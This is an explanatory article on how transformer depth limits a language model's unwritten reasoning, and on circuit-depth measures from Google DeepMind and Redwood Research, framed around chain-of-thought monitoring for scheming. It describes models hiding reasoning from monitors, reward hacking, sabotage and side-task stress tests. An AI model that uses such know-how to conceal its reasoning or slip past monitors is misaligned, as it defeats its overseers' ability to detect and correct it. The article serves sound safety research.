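# Layer count and architectural depth as limits on a language model's unseen reasoning

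## What a language model can compute before it writes a word

A large language model continues text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats. Nearly all current models are transformers, a kind of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many dependent steps of computation it can perform before the next token appears. Many models now write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and developers read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. Developers therefore want to know how much a model could work out without writing anything, and the number of layers has become a rough gauge of that.

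### How a transformer produces a token

At each input token's position, the model holds a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector starts as a standard entry for that token and changes as it passes through the layers. Its length is called the hidden dimension. According to Lee and Trott's *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, the largest version of GPT-3, the model behind the original ChatGPT, has a hidden dimension of 12,288 and 96 layers. A forward pass is one run of the network, from the input tokens through all the layers to the next output token.

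A layer first applies attention, which moves information between positions. In a sentence about John and his bank, for example, attention can copy information from the vector for "John" into the vector for "his". A feed-forward network (also called an MLP) then processes each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at a position as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it and adds its own result, which stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it.

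Lee and Trott describe an experiment in which researchers at Brown University asked a 24-layer version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, for the capital of Poland and recorded the word the model ranked first after each layer. The top word looked random through the first 15 layers, was "Poland" from layer 16 to layer 19, and was "Warsaw" from layer 20 onwards. The feed-forward network in layer 20 had added a vector that turns countries into their capitals, and when the researchers disabled that network, the model no longer produced "Warsaw".

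After the pass, the model appends the new token and runs again on the longer text. Each position depends only on itself and the tokens before it, so its vectors stay the same when a token is added. Instead of recomputing them, the software stores the vectors that attention needs from earlier tokens at every layer in the KV cache (for "keys" and "values"). Through the cache, a later token can use the model's internal computations at earlier positions as well as the written text.

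### The only way back down

When the model processes a new token at layer 40, attention can draw on the vectors of earlier tokens only as they stood on entering layer 40, not as they stood at layer 90. Information can move up the layers at one position, or move to a later position as it goes up, but inside the network it never moves to a lower layer. The limits on unseen reasoning depend on this restriction. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, describe these routes as paths on a grid that go only "up" or "right".

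A written token carries information from the top of the stack back to the bottom. The top layer's result at one position determines the next token, which then enters the bottom layer at the following position and can be processed by all the layers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, bases a safety argument on this fact. It points out that in a transformer, information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the chain of thought.

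The forecast *AI 2027*, in a passage that *an idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* reproduces, estimates that with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, one token carries log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits of information. That is roughly the content of a single number, while the vector at each position holds thousands of numbers. The same passage compares the model to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep writing thoughts down to know what is going on a few minutes later.

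The comparison overstates the loss, because the KV cache preserves much information that never appears in the text. A commenter on *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post from the research group Aether, says more precisely that unseen reasoning can extend across an entire reasoning trace but must stay shallow, because only writing text and reading it back adds depth.

### Serial and parallel work

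A school with a thousand exam papers to mark can hire a thousand markers and finish in the time it takes to mark one paper. But a thousand people on a treasure hunt need as long as one person, because each clue is needed to find the next. Extra people speed up parallel work like marking, but not serial work like the hunt.

Transformers do much more work in parallel than in series. Each layer of GPT-3 contains 96 attention heads, units that move information between positions independently of one another. Lee and Trott calculate that the model's 96 layers therefore perform 9,216 attention operations for every new token. Because heads in the same layer run at the same time, at most 96 of these operations can form a chain in which each depends on the result of the one before.

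Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, traced a small chain of this kind in GPT-2, involving nine heads but only three steps in series. The prompt was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". First, two heads marked the second "John" as a repeat. Then four heads used that mark to block the copying of "John". Finally, three heads copied "Mary" to the end of the sentence.

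Designers accepted this imbalance for the sake of training. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* explains that during training the text already exists, so the network can process all its words at once and engineers can split the work across many processors. In ordinary use this advantage largely disappears, because the model has to produce its tokens one at a time.

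A model with 100 layers can take at most 100 layer-steps in series before it produces the next token, where a layer-step is one pass through one layer. A longer prompt does not raise this limit, because moving information to another position also uses a layer. A larger hidden dimension does not raise it either, because it only adds work done in parallel. If the model writes 1,000 tokens and takes each of them back in as input, the longest possible chain grows to 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 layer-steps. The model gets near that maximum only if each token, which holds about 17 bits, carries forward what the next pass needs.

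That long chain goes through a written token at least once every 100 layer-steps. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) likewise note that when a model reasons in ordinary text, its unseen depth over an entire response equals that of one forward pass at full context length.

The Aether post cites Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model from 2025 with 94 layers. It also counts five successive operations in each layer, three in attention and two in the feed-forward network, for a total of 470 per forward pass. The same model's depth can therefore be given as 94 or 470, which is one reason more careful work uses circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory, instead of layer count. Both figures assume that the model uses each layer once per token, but looped and recurrent designs reuse layers.

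### From a cap on steps to visible plotting

Researchers do this counting because they worry about scheming, in which a model behaves as though it shared its developers' goals while pursuing others they would reject. A schemer's actions may look fine for a long time, so safety researchers would like to catch the planning itself. They use CoT monitors, automated systems that read a model's reasoning and flag anything suspicious. These have had some success. Korbak and colleagues note that when models exploit flaws in their training or sabotage a task, their reasoning often shows it openly, in phrases such as "Let's hack". *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that OpenAI caught misaligned behaviour this way while training a model.

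A chain-of-thought monitor cannot detect planning that the model never writes down. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore calls for evidence that models "cannot cause catastrophes through single forward passes alone".

Korbak and colleagues give two grounds for expecting the planning to reach the text. One is propensity: models tend to reason aloud even when they could manage without. They do not put much weight on it, because a model might learn that it is under observation, or training might reward short reasoning. The other ground is necessity, and here the architecture comes in. Applied to scheming, their argument runs as follows:

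1. Working out a deceptive strategy takes many dependent steps.
2. The architecture caps the number of dependent steps a model can take between one written token and the next.
3. So the working must appear in the text.

Their own wording is broader and more guarded. They discuss severe harms in general, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, and say that any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning must pass through the chain of thought "at some point". They separately claim that people can by default understand the reasoning they find there, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as humans do.

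The second premise is the firmest of the three lines because it follows from the model's architecture. The first is a conjecture about deception. Korbak and colleagues think it probably holds for harms that require planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they call it an open question whether the most serious harms in general need difficult reasoning. The argument also requires "many" to mean more than the cap, so it needs at least a rough estimate of how many steps deception takes.

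The conclusion is too strong. The premises show only that something the model uses in its reasoning must appear in the text, and Korbak and colleagues concede that this could be the harmless-looking part while the incriminating part stays inside the model. The cap may also force the model to write very little. If a plan needs 300 layer-steps, a 100-layer model has to write only two tokens along the way, and two tokens can look like almost anything. The argument is strong only when the plan needs many times more steps than one pass allows.

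It also assumes, though the three lines don't say so, that a task that takes a person many steps takes the model many steps too. Scheming seems long because a person would have to think it through at length. But the number of steps a person needs depends on the method as well as the task. *Quanta* uses the example of adding two 20-digit numbers on paper. You work from right to left, and each column has to wait for the carry from the one before, so the sum takes 20 steps in series. Computer chips commonly use a different method. The circuit determines for every column at once whether that column would create a carry, pass one along or stop one. It then combines neighbouring columns into pairs, pairs into fours and so on. Five rounds of combining cover all 20 columns, so the chip gets the same sum with much less waiting.

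Language models can shorten their work in a similar way. Sheffield and colleagues discuss a training method that teaches a model to do several steps of its written reasoning within a single forward pass. The method adds no layers, so the unseen depth stays the same, but the model now does unseen what it used to write down. Recall can shorten the work further. GPT-2 reached Warsaw through a fact from training, supplied by one layer, rather than through reasoning.

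Layer count therefore limits how many steps a model can take in sequence, but does not by itself determine what the model can accomplish. No training can give a 100-layer model a 101st layer-step before its next token, but what it accomplishes in those 100 depends on how much it does in parallel and how much it already knows. Mathematical proofs show that no transformer can solve certain problems perfectly in every case, but the computer scientist Daniel Hsu remarked to Quanta Magazine that there may be special cases a model handles "just fine". This matters for scheming because a model would need to solve only the particular case it faces.

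In September 2026, after a press report that OpenAI's new Astra model reused its layers, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, offered reassurance that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim takes this to suggest that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. That may be so, but the figure measures only how many steps the computation takes. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and a model trained three years later could do much more in the same number of steps.

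## From counting layers to measuring circuit depth

"Layer" is a poor unit for measuring depth. The same Qwen3 model has a depth of 94 if one counts its layers, or 470 if one counts the operations inside them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to further ambiguities. Transformers repeatedly normalise their vectors, rescaling the entries to a standard size, and it is unclear whether each normalisation should count as a separate layer. An attention layer also performs several operations in sequence, so it arguably should count for more than a layer that only multiplies its input by a table of weights. These choices hardly matter for a familiar design as long as everyone makes the same ones, but a new design may have no agreed convention.

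Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore count elementary arithmetic steps instead. Their measure, circuit depth, comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires.

### The shallowest equivalent circuit

A circuit in this sense is a diagram of a calculation. Numbers enter on input wires and pass through gates, each of which performs one simple operation. Wires never lead back to an earlier gate, so there are no loops. Brown-Cohen and colleagues permit two kinds of gate:

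- A gate may combine two numbers by an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger of the two. "Associative" means that the grouping makes no difference: (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c).
- A gate may transform a single number by a piecewise analytic function, roughly one made of smooth pieces. Square roots qualify, and so does the ReLU, a common neural-network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero.

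All numbers have the same fixed precision. A network that used far more digits per number than usual would need separate treatment, because each number could hold much more information.

The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Many different circuits compute the same function, and the depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest one:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f ( max over paths P in C ( length of P ) )

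Here f is the function that the trained network computes. The maximum is the length of the longest chain of gates in a circuit, which sets the running time even if every gate has its own processor. The minimum is taken over all allowed circuits that compute f, so writing the calculation in a roundabout way does not make the network deeper. The definition also limits the circuit's size to a polynomial in the number of the network's parameters (its adjustable weights), which excludes a lookup table that stores an answer for every possible input.

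Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn this into opaque serial depth by marking certain points in the computation as readable and measuring the depth between them. They treat every token in an ordinary transformer as readable, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass at full context length.

Most of the arithmetic in that pass is adding long lists of numbers, since each entry of a new vector is a weighted sum of all the entries of an old one. A gate can add only two numbers, so the circuit works in pairs, as a chip does with carries. Eight numbers become four, then two, then one, in three rounds. Each round halves the list, so adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up. A list of 1,152 numbers takes 11 rounds, and a list twice as long takes 12. No arrangement of two-input gates can use fewer rounds, because after k rounds a result can depend on at most 2ᵏ inputs.

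Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a tiny network. It has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

1. In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies a ReLU. The four units work at the same time, so the layer takes 2 steps.
2. In the second hidden layer, each unit multiplies the four results by weights (1 step), adds them up (2 steps) and applies a ReLU (1 step). That makes 4.
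3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds them up (2 steps), which makes 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The network performs 47 operations in all, but its longest chain of dependent operations has only nine. If each hidden layer had eight units instead of four, the number of operations would rise to 159, but the depth would rise only to 11.

### The depth of Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. They had another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, draft the calculations from the published code, then checked the results. Each Gemma 3 model's name gives its approximate size in billions of parameters.

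| Model | Layers | Width | Context (tokens) | Depth by hand | Depth by calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 32,768 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 128,000 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 3,840 | 128,000 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 128,000 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Most of the increase in depth comes from the number of layers, which grows 2.4-fold.

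The calculation for the 1B model also settles the two questions about what a layer is. In 22 of its 26 layers, attention covers only the latest 512 tokens. Each of these "sliding" layers takes 169 steps: 71 for attention, 28 for the feed-forward network, 68 for four normalisations and 2 for adding results back into the main vector. Normalisation, which is left out of a layer count, accounts for 40% of such a layer's depth. Attention is two and a half times as deep as the feed-forward network.

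The other four layers are "global", meaning that their attention covers the whole context, and each takes 181 steps at full length. Reading in the token and producing the output add 48 more. The total is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490 steps. Doubling the length of the text adds only two steps to each global layer, or eight in all.

Such calculations can take several hours for a new architecture, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a calculator that does them in seconds. It works on models written in JAX, a library for numerical computing, and adds up the steps along the longest path through the code. It covers about 75 kinds of operation, most of which count as one step, or as zero if they only move numbers around. The calculator needs the architecture but not the trained weights, so a developer can use it before training begins.

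Its figures for Gemma 3 are about 28% too high because it follows the calculation as the programmer wrote it and misses shortcuts. Suppose a program multiplies six numbers by weights, adds up the products and then adds a constant. As written, this takes five steps, with one for the multiplications, three for summing the products in pairs and one for adding the constant. But including the constant in the sum as a seventh number still takes only three steps, so four are enough in total.

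### Layers against width

Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research use a related measure, NLS depth, and give a formula that approximates it for a standard transformer:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the width and S is the number of tokens in the context. The half-brackets mean "rounded up".

The terms in the bracket correspond to sums that each layer must do in sequence. Four of these sums, two in attention and two in the feed-forward network, run over vectors about as long as the main one, which gives 4⌈log₂ d⌉. Another sum gathers information from all S tokens. The 17 consists of 7 steps for comparing tokens within an attention head of typical size, 2 because the feed-forward network's inner vector is usually four times as long as the main one, and 8 for everything else.

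A model with 100 layers, a width of 16,384 (2¹⁴) and a context of about a million tokens (2²⁰) takes 4 × 14 + 20 + 17 = 93 steps per layer, or 9,300 in total. Doubling the width adds one step to each of four sums in every layer, for an increase of 400 steps, or about 4%. Doubling the number of layers adds 9,300. Reaching 18,600 steps through width alone would require a width of more than 137 billion numbers at every token position.

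Those 400 steps are only the increase in the chain's length. A weight matrix in the wider model has twice as many rows and columns, so each layer does roughly four times as many multiplications, and the formula leaves out nearly all of that extra parallel work.

Context length affects circuit depth about as little as width does. Sheffield and colleagues note that for a model with a width of 4,000, increasing the context from one token to a billion would less than double the depth.

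Developers usually enlarge several dimensions of a model at once. Sheffield and colleagues find that NLS depth in open models has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters (those used for each token), so ten times as many active parameters would correspond to about 1.8 times the depth. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect depth to double every three to four years. They know of no open reasoning model with an NLS depth above 17,000.

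They also find that NLS depth follows layer count closely across open models, so for ordinary transformers, counting layers gives much the same ranking with far less effort. Circuit depth is more useful when a layer contains something unusual, but it can be misleading there too. For example, a small repeated calculation inflates the figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese open model.

### Why one model has two depths

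Sheffield and colleagues also analyzed Gemma 3 1B in detail and arrived at 1,954, less than half of Google DeepMind's 4,490. They use more powerful gates, each of which can be any function that takes two 32-bit numbers (a common precision in computing) and returns one. They also replace the polynomial size limit with a fixed ceiling of 10²⁶ gates, because they argue that "polynomial" has a clear meaning only for a family of growing networks, not for a single network.

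The circuit may round differently from the real model or add numbers in another order, as long as its outputs stay materially the same. A shallower model that only matches the real model's test scores does not count.

They save steps in three ways:

- **Packing.** Gemma stores its internal values as 16-bit numbers, so two fit into one 32-bit word. The first round of a sum can then handle four numbers per gate instead of two.
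- **Fusing.** One gate can do several small operations at once. It can multiply two inputs by fixed weights, add the results and apply a ReLU, which would take three steps under Google DeepMind's rules.
- **Parallelising.** Some operations that the program lists one after another can run at the same time.

With these savings a sliding layer takes 73 steps and a global layer 79, and producing the output takes 32. The total is 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954.

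The gates explain only part of the gap. In the sliding layers, the count falls from 169 to 73. The four normalisations and the two additions that go with them take 70 steps in Google DeepMind's calculation but add only 6 in Redwood's, which accounts for 64 of the 96 steps saved. This saving comes mainly from parallelising. To normalise a vector, a model divides it by a single number that reflects its overall size. The result is the same whether the model divides before or after the next multiplication by weights. A circuit can therefore start the multiplication at once, calculate the divisor in parallel and divide at the end. Google DeepMind's calculation finishes the normalisation first, but its gate rules don't require this. A better circuit under the same rules would bring 4,490 down considerably.

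Both numbers are upper limits on the minimum depth of Gemma 3 1B, because each comes from a particular circuit and a shallower one may exist. Finding the minimum itself would require ruling out every shallower circuit, and nobody has a practical way to do that for a network of this size. A lower limit is easy to find but very low. The next token can depend on any of 32,768 earlier ones, and two-input gates need at least 15 rounds to combine that many inputs. Under Redwood's rules, the minimum therefore lies between 15 and 1,954.

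For a safety argument, this error is in the right direction, because an upper bound may overstate the number of unseen steps but cannot understate it. The error is a bigger problem when comparing models, because one model may have a lower figure than another either because it is shallower or because someone worked harder to reduce the depth of its circuit.

Sheffield and colleagues therefore advise companies with secret architectures to report depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's depth, using the same method and the same amount of effort for both. The Gemma 3 family shows why this helps. Redwood's formula gives a depth of 1,976 for the 1B model and 5,332 for the 27B, while Google DeepMind's hand-calculated figures are both more than twice as high. But the larger model is 2.7 times as deep as the smaller by the first method and 2.6 times by the second, so the two methods nearly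 agree on the ratio.

Jakub Pachocki's assurance that Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4 takes this form, and *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* credits it with calming the worst fears. But it follows only half of the advice. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders cannot convert the multiple into a number of steps. The comparison with GPT-4 may also understate how much depth increased with Astra. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best models just before Astra were somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were.

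### Are mixture-of-experts models shallower?

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Where an ordinary ("dense") transformer has one feed-forward network in each layer, these have dozens, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The model can then hold many more parameters without using them all on every token.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their calculator on a plain mixture-of-experts design in which each token uses eight of the 64 experts in each layer. The model has about 91 billion parameters and uses about 11 billion per token. Its calculated depth was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of parameters per token. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than dense ones.

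But the two models differ in much more than their experts:

| | Mixture-of-experts design | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 28 | 48 |
| Width | 2,048 | 3,840 |
| Context (tokens) | 512 | 128,000 |
| Calculated depth | 4,096 | 11,268 |
| Depth per layer | 146 | 235 |

The number of layers matters most. If Gemma 3 12B had 28 layers at its present 235 steps each, its depth would be about 6,600. The large difference in context length has almost no effect. By the hand formula, cutting Gemma's context to 512 tokens removes only 128 of 8,754 steps. The difference in width accounts for about eight steps per layer.

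With all three combined, the hand formula gives about 4,700 for a dense Gemma-style model with 28 layers, a width of 2,048, a context of 512 tokens and an ordinary-sized feed-forward network. Adding the calculator's usual 28% brings this to about 6,000.

Much of the remaining difference may come from normalisation. Gemma 3 normalises its vectors at several points where plainer transformers do not, and without those extra operations the estimate falls from 6,000 to about 4,400. The specification of the mixture-of-experts design does not list its normalisations, so this part of the explanation is a guess. If the guess is right, a dense model of the same shape would be nearly as shallow, and the experts would have little to do with the result.

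A later comparison gave the opposite result. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used the same calculator on Gemma 4, the next generation of the family, with a context of about 256,000 tokens. They got a depth of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, and 13,750 for the larger dense model, Gemma 4 31B.

This result is also misleading, as Engels and colleagues explain. To run efficiently, the software sorts the tokens by expert, so that each expert can process its share in one batch, and then restores their original order. Sorting a long list takes many dependent steps. Because the software undoes the sort, the sort doesn't affect what the model computes, and the shallowest circuit would leave it out. The calculator cannot detect this, so it counts the sort in every layer.

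Depth per layer shows the size of the distortion. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 30 layers, according to *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), so its calculated depth is 708 steps per layer. The two smallest dense models in the family, E2B and E4B, have calculated depths of 8,978 and 10,886. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) does not state their layer counts, but its figures for how many layers share a KV cache, 20/35 and 18/42, suggest 35 and 42 layers, or 257 and 259 steps per layer. Differences in normalisation cannot explain this contrast, because the report describes a single scheme for the whole family.

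At about 260 steps per layer, the mixture-of-experts model would have a depth of roughly 7,800, well below the 31B model's 13,750. This would restore the original order, but the difference would again come mainly from the number of layers, since the mixture-of-experts model would need more than 50 layers at that rate to reach 13,750 steps.

The calculator's error varies between models rather than staying at 28%. Its figure for Gemma 4's mixture-of-experts model seems to be nearly three times too high, and dividing that figure by a dense model's would not cancel the error. The ratio of two models' figures is reliable only if both are too high by about the same factor.

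Experts in the same layer run in parallel, so they add little depth. Engels and colleagues use the same formula for dense and mixture-of-experts models to describe how depth grows with layers, width and context. A mixture-of-experts model is shallow if it has few layers, but it can have many. Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, is a mixture-of-experts model with 94 layers, about 50% more than the largest Gemma 3 model.

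## Which intermediate outputs count as readable

A model's depth figure depends on which outputs people agree to treat as readable. These outputs, called "interpretable bottlenecks", end an unseen path. The figure of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B holds only if every written token counts as readable. If the tokens did not count as readable, the path would continue from one forward pass into the next, and a 1,000-token answer would have a depth of about 4.5 million.

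Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no precise definition of interpretability exists to settle the matter. They suggest two tests instead.

### Answering questions and tracing the training

One test of readability is whether people can answer questions about a computation from the output alone. Researchers choose a fact they know but the reader doesn't, and ask the reader to work it out from the model's reasoning. For example, they might change some of the prompts and ask which ones they changed. The reader is usually another language model, because people are slower.

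In a harder version, researchers look for questions the reader cannot answer. They choose a task that a model can do only by writing out its reasoning, and prompt the model to hide what it is doing from a monitor. Models have mostly struggled to hide it, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning would eventually teach them how.

The other test concerns what training optimised the output for. Since models learn to use words as people do by imitating their writing, Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether training tied the output directly to human writing or human approval, and how strongly other incentives pulled it away. They rank six kinds of output, roughly from most to least readable:

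1. the written reasoning of a model trained only to imitate text and satisfy human raters
2. the drafts of a text diffusion model, which revises a whole passage at once
3. the written reasoning of a model that has also learned by trial and error on hard problems (reinforcement learning)
4. blends of several tokens
5. internal vectors that the model feeds back to itself as input
6. ordinary internal vectors

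They treat everything down to blended tokens as readable for now, but warn that much more reinforcement learning could make written reasoning harder to understand. They also note that a readable output shows only what the model had worked out by that point. If the answer is 8 in one draft and 7 in the next, a reader can see that the model changed its answer but not why.

### Redwood's four conditions

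The training test leaves open how much reinforcement learning is too much. Two people could disagree about the same model, and their depth figures would then differ by a factor of thousands. Sheffield and colleagues wanted a rule that a developer could apply before training, knowing only the architecture, the training recipe and how the model will run. They call an output "natural-language-rooted" if it meets four conditions:

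- The model first learned to produce the output by imitating material that people can understand.
- The output contains only symbols that got their meaning from that material, apart from a few with an assigned meaning, such as an end-of-text marker.
- Nobody has modified the model to use those symbols as a code for some other kind of data.
- Training passes no gradients back through the output.

Training computes gradients by working backwards from a network's errors to find how a small change to each number would have improved the result. If gradients pass through an intermediate output, training can reshape it into whatever form helps later layers, whether or not it means anything to a person. In an ordinary language model, choosing a token blocks gradients, because there is no small step from "cat" to "dog". Reinforcement learning only makes the model more or less likely to choose particular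 tokens. Sheffield and colleagues think their other three conditions already imply that gradients must not pass through the output, but they state this condition separately because breaking it is an especially likely way for reasoning to become unreadable.

They interpret "material that people can understand" broadly, to include code, images, audio and other models' output if it is rooted in natural language. This leaves a gap, because a shallow model could train on text from a much deeper one and learn skills it would not have developed alone, such as hiding messages in its reasoning. They ask developers to disclose such training.

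Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) argues for judging designs early because dropping an architecture is cheaper before a company has invested heavily in it.

### Garbled text, invented tokens, blends and translations

**Garbled reasoning** counts as readable under Redwood's rule, even if nobody can follow it. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that the open models R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. The finding for R1 is doubtful, because when another researcher reran the test through a different hosting company, the gibberish almost disappeared and R1 got more questions right, which suggests the original setup was faulty.

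Sheffield and colleagues accept this result of their rule because a developer cannot know before training whether a model's reasoning will become garbled. They also suspect that garbling will be easier to fix in models with low depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' tests could give the opposite verdict on a badly garbled model.

**Invented reasoning tokens** do not count. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, gave language models a set of new tokens that began with random vectors and no meaning. The models learned to use them in three stages:

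1. The model saw a problem, a written solution, a string of the new tokens and the answer. While producing the answer it could look at the problem and the new tokens but not at the written solution, so anything useful in the solution had to reach the answer through the new tokens.
2. The model practised producing the tokens from the problem alone. The researchers alternated between these first two stages.
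3. Reinforcement learning rewarded token strings that led to good answers.

In their illustration, 13 codes such as "AE" and "BB" replace eight written steps of a problem about a car journey. The method used up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens than written reasoning, with comparable performance. The codes follow a frequency pattern like that of words in a natural language, but nothing ties them to human meanings, so under Redwood's rule each one adds another forward pass to the unseen path. Thirteen codes would make the unseen reasoning about 13 times as deep as a single pass, while the longer written version would add no unseen depth.

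**Blended tokens** divide the two groups. Instead of choosing one next token, a model can average the vectors of all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, and take the result as its next input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count this as readable because the blend still consists of tokens and the model's training has not changed. Sheffield and colleagues reject it because the model never met such averages while learning from human text. A person can read the list of candidates and their probabilities, but that does not show what the model makes of their average. Over 1,000 steps, the disagreement changes the depth by a factor of about 1,000. (Whether a blend really carries several lines of thought is a separate question.)

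**Vectors translated into text** may not count as readable, even if the text looks clear. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports on pairs of models trained at Anthropic. One model describes an internal vector in words, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description. The pair is trained to rebuild the vector accurately, which does not require the description to be readable or true.

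The researchers kept the text readable mainly by first training both models on summaries written by Claude. Without this step, some early runs produced gibberish even as the models got better at rebuilding the vectors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough further training would probably make the pair develop a hidden code, though they have not seen this happen. In a later experiment on a small open model, researchers started one pair on deliberately false summaries. It captured 68% of the variation in the vectors, against 70% for a normal pair. More than 99% of its statements were implausible, but so were about 92% of the normal pair's.

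Sheffield and colleagues imagine a developer who runs a model many times in a row, using such a pair to pass the final vectors from each run to the next as English. If the rebuilding were nearly perfect, the developer could remove the English and pass the vectors directly without changing the model's behaviour. They rule this design out because its words have become a code for vectors. Using the pair only to inspect an ordinary model does not count against it.

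### Is DiffusionGemma 1.1 or 28.6 times as deep?

Google's DiffusionGemma, released in June 2026, adapts Gemma 4 26B-A4B to write 256 tokens at a time. It starts from a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. After each revision it keeps the tokens predicted with fairly high confidence and randomises the rest. It also passes on a vector for each position that blends all the candidate tokens there. The model's depth therefore depends on whether these blends count as readable.

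Engels and colleagues calculated its depth both ways and compared it with 21,235 for the ordinary Gemma 4 model:

| Intermediate states | Calculated depth | Multiple of Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| Not readable, 48 revisions | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The two figures differ by 47 extra revisions of 12,435 steps each. In practice, DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would give a depth of about 160,000 to 210,000, or eight to ten times Gemma 4's. All these multiples are rough, because the calculator overstates the depth of mixture-of-experts models.

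To find out whether the blends are readable, Engels and colleagues first reduced the blend at each position to either its eight most likely tokens or only those with a probability above 3%. They also flattened the differences among the remaining tokens. Under either limit, DiffusionGemma did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. A few tokens per position therefore seem to hold everything it needs from the blends for these tests.

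They then used 800 real user prompts to check whether those tokens were understandable. A token counted as understandable if it matched the final text within ten positions either side, or was close in meaning to one of those words. With the 3% limit, more than 85% of tokens passed even in the earliest revisions. The eight-token limit gave a worse result because, late in the process, the model often assigns high probability to only one token, and the other seven look like noise. Engels and colleagues cannot rule out that this apparent noise carries reasoning.

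The matching rule is loose. It covers 21 positions and accepts the 50 nearest neighbours of each final token, so about a thousand different tokens could count as a match. A match shows only that a token resembles one in the final text, not that the model uses it in its ordinary sense.

Monitors that read only the finished text did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. But the responses in these tests spanned many blocks, and DiffusionGemma finishes one block before starting the next, so much of the reasoning had to pass through ordinary text. The tests might miss reasoning hidden within a single block.

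Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the following terms and then replaced it with "Gold". The 3 was necessary to the calculation but did not appear in the answer, so a monitor would have had to read the intermediate drafts to see it. Reading the drafts would make monitoring slower and more expensive.

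Sheffield and colleagues still count DiffusionGemma's intermediate states as unreadable. They doubt that tools for interpreting internal vectors can fully replace written reasoning, and they expect these tools to work less well on larger models. Even the restricted version would fail their conditions, because it still feeds blends back into the model. They accept diffusion models such as LLaDA and Dream, which pass only actual tokens between revisions, but suspect that their drafts will be harder to follow than ordinary reasoning.

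### Legibility, honesty and other possible rules

Engels and colleagues could run their tests only because DiffusionGemma already existed. A developer can apply Redwood's rule before training, but it doesn't predict how the model will write. Of two models with the same NLS depth, one could reason in clear, honest English while the other reasons in gibberish, or in clear English that misrepresents its reasons.

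Redwood Research therefore wants companies to report evidence from finished models as well. In one stress test it proposes, researchers give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and try to get it to complete the side task without alerting a monitor. They begin with a simple instruction, then optimise the prompt and finally fine-tune the model. Redwood also suggests measuring what models can do without written reasoning.

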